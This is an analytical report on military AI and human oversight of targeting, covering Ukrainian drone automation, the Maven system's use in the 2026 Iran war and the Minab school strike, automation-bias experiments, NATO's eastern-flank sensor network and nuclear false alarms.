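Ukraine created its Unmanned Systems Forces as a separate branch of its armed forces in 2024, and Russia announced in November 2025 that it had formed its own drone branch. Most of Ukraine's elite regiment-sized drone units belong to the Unmanned Systems Forces, but the 422nd Regiment is part of the Ground Forces, and the National Guard also has drone units. A Ukrainian rule on who may select targets would therefore have to cover the Ground Forces and the National Guard as well.

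*Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said that drones accounted for 95 per cent of battlefield strikes and called for an "Army of Robots". The phrase suggests more autonomy than the robots have shown. President Volodymyr Zelensky announced earlier that year that ground robots and drones had captured a Russian position without infantry. CSIS found that people had steered the ground robots by remote control in a comparable operation in December 2024.

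Automation may go furthest in shooting down other drones. 24 Kanal reports that Ukraine's defence ministry claims developers can now automate up to 95 per cent of the interception cycle, leaving the operator only to designate the target. Part of the reason is that crews have little time to respond. Ukraine's Zvook sensors recognise drones by their sound at up to 4.8 kilometres and report them within 12 seconds. A jet-powered drone flying at an assumed 500 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 35 seconds, so a crew near the sensor would have 23 seconds left. It might have less time against Russia's newest jet drones, because ISW thinks their silent final approach may let them evade some acoustic sensors (Vivdych, November 2026).

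Kokhanovskyy now works on automatic interceptors for Shaheds. Ukrainian rules still require a person to confirm the attack, even though a Shahed has nobody on board. This delays the attack on a real Shahed by a few seconds, but it gives someone a chance to notice if the target is actually a Ukrainian helicopter.

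## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 war with Iran

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, including a primary school. A drone crew in Ukraine, by comparison, usually decides on one target at a time. US Central Command (Centcom) prepared the strikes on Iran with the Maven Smart System. Maven falls outside Directive 3000.09 because it is a decision-support system, and the Pentagon says that people still make every decision to strike.

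### How Maven works

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the software company Palantir took its place. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* infers from Palantir's growth claims that the system has about 80,000 users. 24 Kanal reports that NATO has installed it too.

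A target can pass through Maven in five steps:

1. **Data come in.** Centcom's version drew on 179 sources in 2024, and the number has since grown. They include satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents.
2. **Computer vision marks objects.** Models trained to recognise particular things draw a yellow box around each possible target on the analyst's screen. The analyst confirms or rejects the label.
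3. **Software ranks the targets.** In Iran, Maven suggested hundreds of targets with coordinates and put them in order of importance, according to Washington Post reporting relayed by The Decoder.
4. **Software proposes a weapon.** It compares the available forces by distance, fuel and time to strike. The Guardian adds that it considers weapon stocks and past performance against similar targets, and assesses the legal grounds for the strike.
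5. **A person orders the strike.** The user picks an option, gives the order and watches the result through the same system.

American doctrine adds reviews by imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, so people have several chances to remove a target from the list. However, software doesn't need to detect a building in imagery if it is already in a military database. Staff can load the record that identifies the building into Maven with the rest of the data.

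Unlike computer vision, Anthropic's Claude, the language model that Maven has used so far, lets staff question the data in ordinary English. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the Pentagon's mapping agency, said that such models can find patterns across thousands of detections, draft courses of action and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. Interpreting intent is much closer to human judgement than counting lorries in images. CSIS bases part of its description on Palantir's documents and demonstrations, which are better evidence of what the tools can do than of how Centcom used them.

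### The reported gains

| Reported gain | Who reported it | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 people match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war | Emelia Probasco, a Georgetown University researcher | US Army exercises, 2023–24 |
| Tenfold speed from computer vision, and a further fivefold from language models | Anonymous official at the mapping agency | Interview for Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* |
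| Target lists in minutes instead of hours | People involved in the Pentagon's internal review of the school strike | Preparations for the war with Iran |
| Hours or days of work in seconds | Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Centcom, quoted by RTÉ | War with Iran |

None of these figures measures accuracy, and most come from people inside the military. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. The staffing figure compares an exercise with a real campaign, and it has since been restated as a saving in time. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100, but the passage that CSIS quotes from the original assessment describes a hundredfold cut in staff for the same performance.

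### Thirteen thousand targets

The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck by American forces in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* lists more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air defence targets among them. The White House said all the targets were legitimate military ones, but the New York Times and others reported the destruction of civilian facilities. After three weeks the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS estimate cited by Al-Monitor.

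No published figure separates the targets that Maven found from those that planners already had on file. Claude's role is also unclear. Several news organisations reported that Centcom used it through Maven, but they didn't establish which targets, if any, it helped to choose. The limits that Anthropic defended in its dispute with the Pentagon did not rule out software that proposes targets to a person.

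### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, puts the toll at more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Other counts differ somewhat:

- Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said that 150 students had died. Stewart and Ali, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, could not confirm this independently.
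- Iranian officials gave figures between 168 and 180, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026).
- Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, cited 156 dead in November. They included at least 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents who were trying to get their children out, according to the Iranian news agency Mehr.

Most of these numbers probably come from Iranian authorities, but the American investigators themselves concluded that US missiles hit the school, which makes a very high toll plausible.

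The school stood on land that was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. By 2017, it was walled off from the base and had its own entrances. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database that planners use for targeting. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff loaded this record into Maven, and the school became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

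Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation described further failures to Bloomberg. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which left little time to finalise the target list. Hegseth had cut the teams that work on preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory, and the officials weren't sure that one would have caught the mistake.

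The Pentagon has published none of this. In March Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Centcom, and by September officials said it had been all but complete for months. A separate intelligence review seems to have stalled. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the review was delayed, and Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), from a Russian state outlet citing the same report, adds that the final phase had not begun by July. There was still no official explanation of the strike's causes on 22 November, according to 72news.ru, a Russian regional site relaying The Atlantic.

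Congress has tried to make the Pentagon release its findings. ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) reports that senators sought in June to withhold Hegseth's travel funds until he handed over the investigation. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* described a House provision that would require the report within 30 days of its completion. The Pentagon could avoid that deadline by continuing to call the investigation unfinished.

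United Nations investigators reached a public conclusion sooner, in September. They found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime and said that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

### What ties AI to the error

Some evidence suggests that the way people used AI software contributed to the strike. Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff relied too much on the AI in Maven. The officials could not explain why these staff expected it to warn them about stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials are anonymous and their report is unpublished, so outsiders can't check the claim.

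The school's false classification came from a database record that people had failed to correct. No public evidence shows that computer vision mistook the school for a military building, that Claude selected it, or that Maven malfunctioned. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it, and that nothing shows its software was at fault. The company has an interest in saying so, but its account is compatible with that of the officials. Two people familiar with its contracts said the government is responsible for data quality, although users often come to expect more of a tool than the contract covers.

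Militaries made this kind of mistake before they had Maven. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency, and their databases did not show where the embassy had moved. An outdated record and a rushed staff might therefore have been enough to lead to the destruction of the school in Minab. Maven may have added false reassurance if staff took the absence of a warning to mean that the record was sound.

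### Minutes per target

The pace of the campaign limits how carefully anyone can check a target:

**minutes of attention per target = reviewers × hours worked × 60 ÷ targets**

The Pentagon hasn't published how many people reviewed targets for the war. The table assumes ten-hour shifts and uses invented staff numbers, except for the figure of 20 reviewers, which comes from the Army exercises. Only the daily target counts in the top row come from reports about the war.

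| Assumed staff | 1,000 targets a day | 500 a day | 300 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 reviewers | 12 min | 24 min | 40 min |
| 5 lawyers | 3 min | 6 min | 10 min |
| 1 commander | 36 s | 72 s | 2 min |

The bottom row is the most worrying, because adding analysts doesn't give the commander any more time. She can delegate some approvals, or trust that her staff have done their work, but she can't study a thousand targets in a day.

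These figures are too pessimistic for the first day of a war, because the attacker can check targets beforehand. With ten days to prepare, the 20 reviewers could spend two hours on each of the 1,000 targets, and with three days they could spend 36 minutes. The United States chose when to attack, and the school had been visible in satellite images for almost a decade, so it did not need to skip a check to keep up with the enemy.

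Reviewers also don't have to divide their time equally. Suppose they spend five minutes on each of 900 easy targets, such as a radar in an empty desert. That leaves 7,500 of the 12,000 minutes that 20 people work in a day for the other 100 targets, or 75 minutes each. But they have to know which targets are difficult, and the school would have looked easy because its record listed it as a military facility. A reviewer would have learned nothing from rereading that record for two hours, but might have noticed the football pitch by looking at a recent satellite image for five minutes.

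### Experiments on automation bias

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how readily people change their minds on the advice of an AI. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Horowitz was also the official responsible for the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09.

Each participant learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tails, and practised five times with feedback. In each of ten test rounds, the participant had seven or ten seconds to classify a partly hidden aircraft, and then usually received a recommendation from a supposed teammate. The participant could then keep the first answer or switch. The experiment randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was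 still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

Participants switched in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they could. With an AI adviser, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little familiarity with AI makes people overconfident in it and that more familiarity corrects this. When an AI advised them, people who got every practice round right switched about 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

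The study has some important limits. No lives depended on the participants' answers. Switching was not in itself a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to take advice. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly, which suggests that the estimates for the most knowledgeable people rest on a small group.

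Kahn and her colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had also attended university. To measure automation bias directly, they looked at easier rounds in which participants could check the answer themselves. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. In a model limited to rounds where the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent.

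This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training caused the difference. The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right compared with 52 per cent for the public. The model adjusts for this and for their knowledge of AI, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The cadets were volunteers from a single course, and few if any had the experience of the officers who approve real targets.

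The paper also reports that both groups made the opposite error, which it calls algorithm aversion, by rejecting correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure looks too high. The paper says it examined trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But it counts 516 trials, and 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, four-ninths of them with AI advice, would produce only about 524. The count therefore seems to include almost every trial with AI advice, so many "rejections" may have come from cadets who were already right and had no reason to change their answer.

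Distrust of software can kill people. Kahn and her colleagues cite the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected its output under stress.

Both experiments measured errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice. Centcom staff reportedly made an error of omission, taking no action on old intelligence because they expected Maven to flag it and it didn't. Kahn and her colleagues acknowledge that their design could not test for such errors. They also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software of varying accuracy. If that holds for targeting, each improvement to Maven could make its users a little less careful.

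### Formality or better judgement?

Critics fear that human approval becomes a formality at this pace. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns of "trading out human consideration for a need of speed". The strike on the school in Minab went through a process with many human reviewers, none of whom stopped it. The Pentagon's own targeting doctrine of April 2026 also cautions against relying too heavily on AI output.

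Supporters answer that software frees people to think. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. In an eight-hour shift, that leaves about 14 minutes for analysis. If Maven reduced the gathering to half the shift (an assumed figure), an analyst would have four hours for analysis and could handle about 17 times as many targets while spending as much time on each as before.

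A fast campaign can be careful if commanders use some of the time AI saves for checking. In the days before the attack on Iran, they seem to have used most of that time to prepare to strike more targets sooner. This was a choice about the size and timing of the attack, which commanders would have had to make even with better software.

The argument about better information is strong for Minab because the information existed. An analyst had recorded the changes, and commercial satellites had photographed the playground. A system that connected those sources to the target list could have warned the planners. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg, in the report carried by NDTV, that they would like software to compare targets automatically with public sources such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each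 target, and a person familiar with the work says it has already caught some anomalies.

Such checks could also raise the standard under the rule of precaution, because attackers could hardly argue that a comparison is infeasible when it takes seconds. But staff may come to rely on the new function as some reportedly relied on the old system, and it will miss any school that isn't on a map. The Pentagon could test how alert its reviewers are by secretly adding known civilian sites to the target lists it uses in exercises and counting how many they remove.

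## NATO's drone and sensor network on its eastern flank

Unlike the United States in its war with Iran, NATO would not choose when the fighting began if Russia attacked one of its eastern members. The alliance is therefore building the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative (EFDI), a network of sensors, drones and longer-range weapons meant to find and stop Russian forces near the border. Officers promise that people will decide what the network strikes, which is easy enough if 20 drones cross the border but much harder if 500 do.

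### From a line to a network

General Christopher Donahue, who leads both the US Army in Europe and NATO's land command, presented the plan in July 2025 as the "Eastern Flank Deterrence Line" (Defense News, 2025). NATO has since dropped the word "line". The American Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance has published a text of the concept, which describes EFDI as a "distributed system of capabilities" with no fixed positions. Armies still have to develop and field 50 of these capabilities. EFDI will cover 3,500 kilometres of border, according to TechRadar.

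Lieutenant Colonel Sam Rosenberg, who led the work on the concept, explains its purpose in an interview with Manea (2026), in *Interview with Sam Rosenberg*. He expects Russia to seize a piece of territory before the allies can agree on a response, and then to use nuclear threats to keep it. NATO wants to prevent this with a zone along the border in which mostly machines operate. It has three layers:

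- **Detection:** sensors on the ground and in the air pick up Russian movements.
- **Disruption:** cheap attack drones and bomber drones wear down the advancing force.
- **Destruction:** artillery, missiles and longer-range drones hit whatever is left.

A "data backbone" connects the layers, so one country can fire at a threat that another has detected, even though each keeps its data in its own cloud. At a trial in Wiesbaden in June 2026, engineers sent Lithuanian radar data to devices of the kind Finnish platoon leaders would carry, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). Participants compared the old way of sharing data to a telephone switchboard and the new one to a radio channel. Linking every pair of 1,000 systems directly takes 499,500 connections, while linking each system to a common channel takes 1,000.

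NATO calls this network a kill web. *NATO's AI 'Kill Web' on its eastern flank* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises internal documents obtained by the German tabloid Bild. In the older kill chain, a drone reported a target to headquarters, analysts checked it, and a firing order went down the chain of command. In the web, another node takes over if one fails, which makes the network harder to destroy. A drone's report can also go straight to a suitable weapon without analysts checking the target, unless NATO deliberately keeps that step.

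Much of NATO's drone and sensor network on its eastern flank doesn't exist yet. Rozouvan, in *NATO plans first cross border sensor-to-shooter test*, reports that in May 2026 NATO was planning to hold, by the end of the year, its first test in which data from one country would guide a response by another. Adamowski (2026), in *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year*, reports that NATO's deterrence initiative should have an initial ability to counter drones in 2027.

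### What officers say the machine may do

Major Ben Schiff, who manages the data backbone, makes the clearest promise that software will do most of the flying but a person will decide whether to strike.

More ambitiously, Brigadier Chris Gent of NATO's land command wants sensors to "trigger each other's effectors" (weapons or jammers) "across international boundaries". He told Ruitenberg (2026), in *NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around ‘autonomous zone’*, that one remaining hurdle is that nations differ on whether to allow autonomous sensors to fire effectors. This suggests that not every ally insists that a person approve each strike.

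SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* quotes Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the head of AI in NATO's Maven task force, as saying that one machine must communicate directly with another and "the human can only get involved when they have to". He was talking mainly about moving data quickly, so the remark isn't evidence of a plan to automate firing. However, he didn't say when a human would have to get involved.

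Rosenberg lists "autonomy authorities", meaning who may let a machine do what, among the gaps NATO still has to close, though he considers these gaps solvable. He also says the units in the uncrewed zone will largely be Finnish, Polish, Baltic, German and Dutch. The American directive on autonomous weapons doesn't bind those forces, and NATO's own principles leave the difficult cases to each country. Schiff's promise is therefore one officer's expectation of how the network will work, and any country operating it could adopt a looser rule.

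### Maven and the Latvian trials

NATO acquired its own version of Maven in 2025. Its military headquarters announced on 30 June 2026 that the system had reached full operational capability on 22 June (Rozouvan, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*). *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, 2026) adds the word "technical", which is probably more accurate. The software meets the headquarters' requirements and may run on the classified network, but that doesn't mean staff know how to use it well.

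The system has more than 10,000 users. Colonel Arnel David, who directs the task force, complained in Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* about mid-ranking officers who would rather stick with PowerPoint. Their reluctance may slow the project, but the strike on the school in Minab makes it hard to dismiss all of it as stubbornness.

David also wants to "connect a multinational sensor-shooter kill chain", according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*, which would extend Maven well beyond headquarters planning. Some allies are uneasy about relying on Palantir, an American supplier, for this. The Dutch House of Representatives has called for an alternative within two years, and France has tested its own command system, Arcadia.

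In October 2026 NATO ran two weeks of experiments in Latvia, ending with an event called NATO FUSE. *Destroying 9 million drones a year* (Cazalet, 2026) describes how the trials combined three programmes. One connects sensors, commanders and weapons, another turns their data into a shared picture of targets with options for the commander, and the third brings together defences against drones. NATO aims for the targeting programme to cut the time between information and decision by more than 50 per cent while people keep authority over engagements, according to IBTimes UK's *NATO Is Testing AI To Speed up Targeting*. NATO calls the trials experiments rather than a procurement programme.

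Cutting the time by this much could help or harm human judgement. A commander has two more minutes to think if a report reaches her in two minutes instead of four, but she has less time to think if she simply has to decide twice as fast.

### A mass attack in numbers

Suppose that a large number of drones cross the border together and head for airfields and depots 60 kilometres away. Ten officers may approve interceptions. Data take four minutes to reach their screens, and an interceptor needs three minutes to reach its target. These figures are invented, but the relationship between them holds generally:

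**seconds per approval = officers × seconds left ÷ drones**

The seconds left are the drones' flight time minus the data delay and the interceptor's flight time.

| | Propeller drones, 180 km/h | Jet drones, 480 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Detection to impact | 20 min | 7.5 min |
| Left for approvals | 13 min | 30 s |
| Time per drone, attack of 20 | 6.5 min | 15 s |
| Time per drone, attack of 500 | 16 s | 0.6 s |
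| Most drones the officers can check at 20 s each | 390 | 10 |
| The same with half the data delay | 450 | 70 |

Twenty seconds might be enough to check a drone's course and confirm that no friendly aircraft is nearby. At that rate, individual approval becomes unworkable at about 390 propeller drones but at only ten jet drones.

Halving the data delay makes little difference against the slow drones, but it lets the officers check seven times as many fast ones. NATO's aim is therefore worthwhile, even if 430 of the 500 jet drones would still arrive before anyone had approved an interception. The real limit would be lower, because interceptors miss and sensors give false alarms. In Castanet's *A new system to identify and take down Russian drones*, NATO officials told the Associated Press that people can mistake drones for birds or planes.

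The case for approving each shot individually is stronger when the drones don't arrive together. If 500 drones arrive over ten hours, ten officers sharing the work have 12 minutes for each drone. Many large raids on Ukraine have lasted for hours, so the number of drones alone doesn't show that people can't keep up. But an attacker who knows that NATO approves each shot individually has a good reason to send all the drones at once.

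### Approving more than one drone at a time

When officers can't approve each interception, they could approve a group of drones, an area or a period of time.

An officer approving targets as a group might look at a formation of 120 drones, examine a few closely and order the interception of them all. She would still have selected the targets, at least in the sense that the chair of the Geneva talks gave to a "specific group". But the interceptors could also hit something else flying in the formation, such as a friendly reconnaissance drone.

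To approve an area, an operator would mark a block of airspace and let interceptors attack every drone they recognise inside it. The software selects the targets, so the interceptors are autonomous and the operator is on the loop. This is reasonable if air traffic controllers have cleared the block of other aircraft. A Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003 partly because nobody had kept the return routes away from the batteries.

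A time limit works best combined with one of these. If permission expires after 15 minutes, somebody has to decide whether the attack is still going on. Without a limit, an emergency measure could remain in force for the rest of the war.

Approval by area and time is acceptable against drones with nobody on board over friendly territory, but much more dangerous against forces on the ground. A Latvian commander told Ruitenberg that in the grey zone between the armies in Ukraine "any movement is destroyed". If NATO applied that rule in its uncrewed zone, a car carrying a fleeing family would be a target. NATO would have to evacuate the zone and still check each vehicle, because some people stay behind or come back.

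### Drones over Poland and Romania

In September 2025 around 20 Russian military drones entered Polish airspace. *Buzzkill*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, describes this as the most serious incursion up to August 2026. Polish and allied jets shot down some of the drones. Poland invoked Article 4 of NATO's treaty, under which allies consult when one of them feels threatened, and NATO began Eastern Sentry, an operation to watch the border more closely. Russia's defence ministry said it had not planned to strike anything in Poland and offered to consult with its Polish counterpart.

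In the first hour, radar operators could count such drones and plot their courses, but they couldn't tell whether Russia had sent them on purpose, perhaps to see how NATO would react, or whether they had strayed from an attack on Ukraine. More sensors would have helped operators track the drones better, but not determine the intent behind them. ECFR notes that Russia can claim such incursions are accidents, "sometimes plausibly, sometimes less so".

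In peacetime, permission to shoot depends on national rules. In May 2026 the Romanian military tracked a drone near Galați and sent two F-16s, but the pilots couldn't fire because of "operational reasons" and "certain legal limitations". The drone hit the roof of a ten-storey building and injured a 14-year-old boy and his mother. The military already knew where the drone was and had jets in the air, so a faster network would have changed little. A cheap interceptor in the right place might have helped, if someone had been allowed to launch it. Poland and Romania are now deploying Merops, an American system that sends small drones after hostile ones. Brigadier General Thomas Lowin told the Associated Press that Merops gives commanders time to decide whether "to shoot or not shoot".

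Incursions continued over the summer. Romania shot down three suspected Russian drones in three days at the end of July. Around the same time, a missile, most probably Russian, fell in a field in Poland's Lublin region, according to Antena 3's *NATO trimite în România avioane F-18 din Spania*. NATO then sent Spanish fighters and anti-drone helicopters to Romania and began to move from "air policing", which mainly targets aircraft, to "air defence", which also covers missiles. By September, the senior US Air Force officer in Europe was implementing a new air defence plan, according to Altman (2026) in *Top U.S. Air Force Officer In Europe Implementing New NATO Air Defense*.

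Speed is useful for shooting down drones. Early warning lets a commander choose to bring a drone down over a field instead of a block of flats, and Gent mentioned where the wreckage falls as one of the questions governments now face. But if the network fires automatically, the commander can no longer wait until a drone has passed a town, or let it run out of fuel over a forest.

Speed is much less useful for deciding what an incursion means. Some drones that enter NATO airspace are Ukrainian. One hit an empty fuel depot in Latvia in spring 2026, which led to a top-level resignation there. Software that labelled every drone from the east as a Russian attack would sometimes identify the wrong country. After the incursion into Poland, the allies could consult before deciding how to respond to Russia, because shooting down drones did not commit them to anything further. They would lose that time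 if the same network also fired automatically at the drones' launch sites.

### One network, many rules

Suppose a Latvian acoustic sensor detects a drone, and the nearest interceptor is in Lithuania and belongs to a German unit. In this invented example, Latvia's rules allow fire at any drone without a transponder, Lithuania's require a camera image first, and Germany's require an officer to approve each shot. NATO could follow the strictest rules everywhere, which would be slow, or the loosest, which might be illegal for the Germans. In practice, the unit that fires would probably follow its own country's rules and any restrictions set by the country it is in.

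The German officer still depends on a Latvian classification that he may not be able to examine. Several countries that rely on the same shared data could also accept the same mistake, as two Patriot batteries did in Iraq in 2003. The network should therefore show an officer whether two reports come from separate sensors or repeat data from the same one.

Software can enforce some national rules. Lubecke says that when staff work on targets, Maven can hide images that the supplying country has tagged "not for targeting". A tag is more reliable than a request in an email, and it makes governments more willing to share data. But a tag can also hide useful information. If the owner of a recent photograph of the school in Minab had barred its use for targeting, the planners would not have seen it. It would be better to let staff use such images to remove targets from the list, but not to add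 them.

Differences between national rules also have a benefit, because an officer whose rules require a closer look may notice what everyone else has missed. His caution does little harm when there are 20 drones, but far more in a mass attack. The allies could agree in advance on a common rule for attacks above a certain size and keep their national rules for smaller ones. Extra officers from neighbouring countries would then increase the number of drones NATO can check, whereas without a common rule they can watch an attack but can't approve anything.

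### How it might look from Moscow

Russian coverage reveals little about the government's view. Mail.ru's *Bild*, a news summary based on the German report, quotes an American army spokesman but no Russian official. Readers have to infer Moscow's likely objections from what NATO officers have published about the concept.

Parts of the initiative look offensive. Rosenberg says the planners first worked on how to destroy three Russian complexes of air defences and missiles that could keep NATO reinforcements away. The published concept describes the initiative as a testing ground for attacks through Russian defences as well, and says NATO can expand the uncrewed zone "to the east ahead of crisis as authorities change". This may only mean moving closer to the border within allied territory, but a Russian planner could reasonably read it as crossing the border before a war has begun.

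According to the U.S. Army's *From the Rubicon to the Cloud*, the side that sees, decides and acts first gains an advantage that can be hard to overcome. If Russian commanders believe this too, each army has a reason to fire early in a crisis, when neither is sure what the other intends.

NATO's answer is that the network is meant to protect the strength of conventional forces and give commanders more time, as Major Matt Blubaugh, a US Army spokesman, says in Antena 3's *NATO ridică o nouă „Cortină de Fier”, cu inteligență artificială*. This argument has some merit. A government that has lost 50 drones is under less pressure to retaliate than one that has lost 50 soldiers, and a Russian government that doubts it can seize territory quickly is less likely to try.

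This argument is convincing for weapons that fire at intruders on allied territory, but it doesn't apply to strikes on air defences inside Russia. Those strikes would have to come early to help reinforcements much, and Moscow could take them for the start of a larger attack. NATO could reduce that danger by requiring a separate political decision for any strike across the border, however quickly the network finds the target, and by telling Russia about this requirement.

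## Nuclear command and early warning

Moscow could misread a real NATO strike, and its warning systems have also reported attacks that nobody had launched. In the best-known case, on 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. Several governments have since promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but not all of them have extended that promise to the warnings those people would act on.

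### The alarm of 26 September 1983

Soviet satellites watched American missile fields, and a computer checked their signals for a launch. In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalled a siren and a red screen showing the word "launch". The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". It soon reported four more missiles and changed the warning to "missile strike".

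Petrov had several reasons for doubt:

- The picture from the satellites' sensors, which his crew could check by eye, did not confirm a launch.
- Radar operators had seen no missiles, although his instructions treated them as a support service and told him to rely on the computer.
- He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles.
- The satellite system had formally entered service only nine months earlier, and officers knew that false alarms happened.
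- The signal had passed 28 or 29 checks, which he wasn't sure was possible in those conditions.

Petrov reported a malfunction, though he later put the odds that the alarm was false at 50-50. After 23 minutes without an explosion, he knew he had been right. A commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

The popular account credits Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, on the assumption that Soviet leaders would have fired if he had confirmed the alarm. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, considers this extremely unlikely. By his reconstruction, several more things had to happen before a launch:

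1. The alarm went up through the command centres of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces to the General Staff, apparently automatically in this case.
2. The General Staff's duty officer set up a conference call with the political and military leadership.
3. The leaders could issue a "preliminary command", which made it possible to transmit a launch order. In peacetime, the missile forces were physically unable to carry one out.
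4. The General Staff waited for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. The leaders decided whether to retaliate.

Podvig argues that even if everyone had believed the alarm, the leaders would probably have stopped at the preliminary command. He warns that the record is fragmentary and depends heavily on memoirs and interviews, but none of the other false alarms he describes set off the launch procedure, which supports his view.

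The episode shows that a person can use knowledge that the software lacks. Petrov could consider how a nuclear war might start, while the computer only had data about flashes of light. The episode is weaker evidence that people are a reliable safeguard, because Petrov was the only officer in his team with a civilian education, and he believed that anyone else on shift would have passed the alarm on as real.

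Less famous incidents are better evidence of how staff usually behave. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about 30 missile-force command centres an order to go on combat alert. Staff at all but one recognised the mistake and ignored the order. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training program on a live computer to impress a visiting party official, and the General Staff received a warning of a Chinese missile attack. The early-warning army cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the supposed missiles were due to land.

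Podvig thinks it helped that operators distrusted their equipment. Better software could remove that distrust, just as improvements to Maven might make its users less careful.

### Why most alarms would be false

The Patriot batteries in Iraq faced few missiles among many friendly aircraft. Nuclear attacks are rarer still, so even a very accurate warning system could be wrong most times it sounded. Suppose that a system examines 1,000 harmless signals a year, such as test rockets and sunlight on clouds, and mistakes one in 1,000 for an attack. Suppose also that a real attack comes once a century and that the system never misses one. These figures are invented, but the calculation works for any others:

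**share of alarms that are real = real alarms ÷ (real alarms + false alarms)**

Over a century, the system would examine 100,000 harmless signals and raise 100 false alarms, along with one real alarm. It would classify 99.9 per cent of signals correctly, but only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real.

| Assumption | Real alarms per century | False alarms per century | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
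| One system, wrong once in 1,000 harmless signals | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Wrong once in 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Wrong once in 100,000 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Two independent systems, each wrong once in 1,000, must agree | 1 | 0.1 | 91% |
| One system, wrong once in 1,000, attacks ten times as likely | 10 | 100 | 9% |

Adding a second warning system protects against false alarms better than making the first one a hundred times as accurate, but only if the two fail for different reasons. Lighting that triggers a false alarm from a satellite does not affect a radar, so the lack of radar detections in 1983 was good evidence that the satellite warning was false. If one AI program merged the data from both systems into a single assessment, an error in that program could affect everything the duty officer saw.

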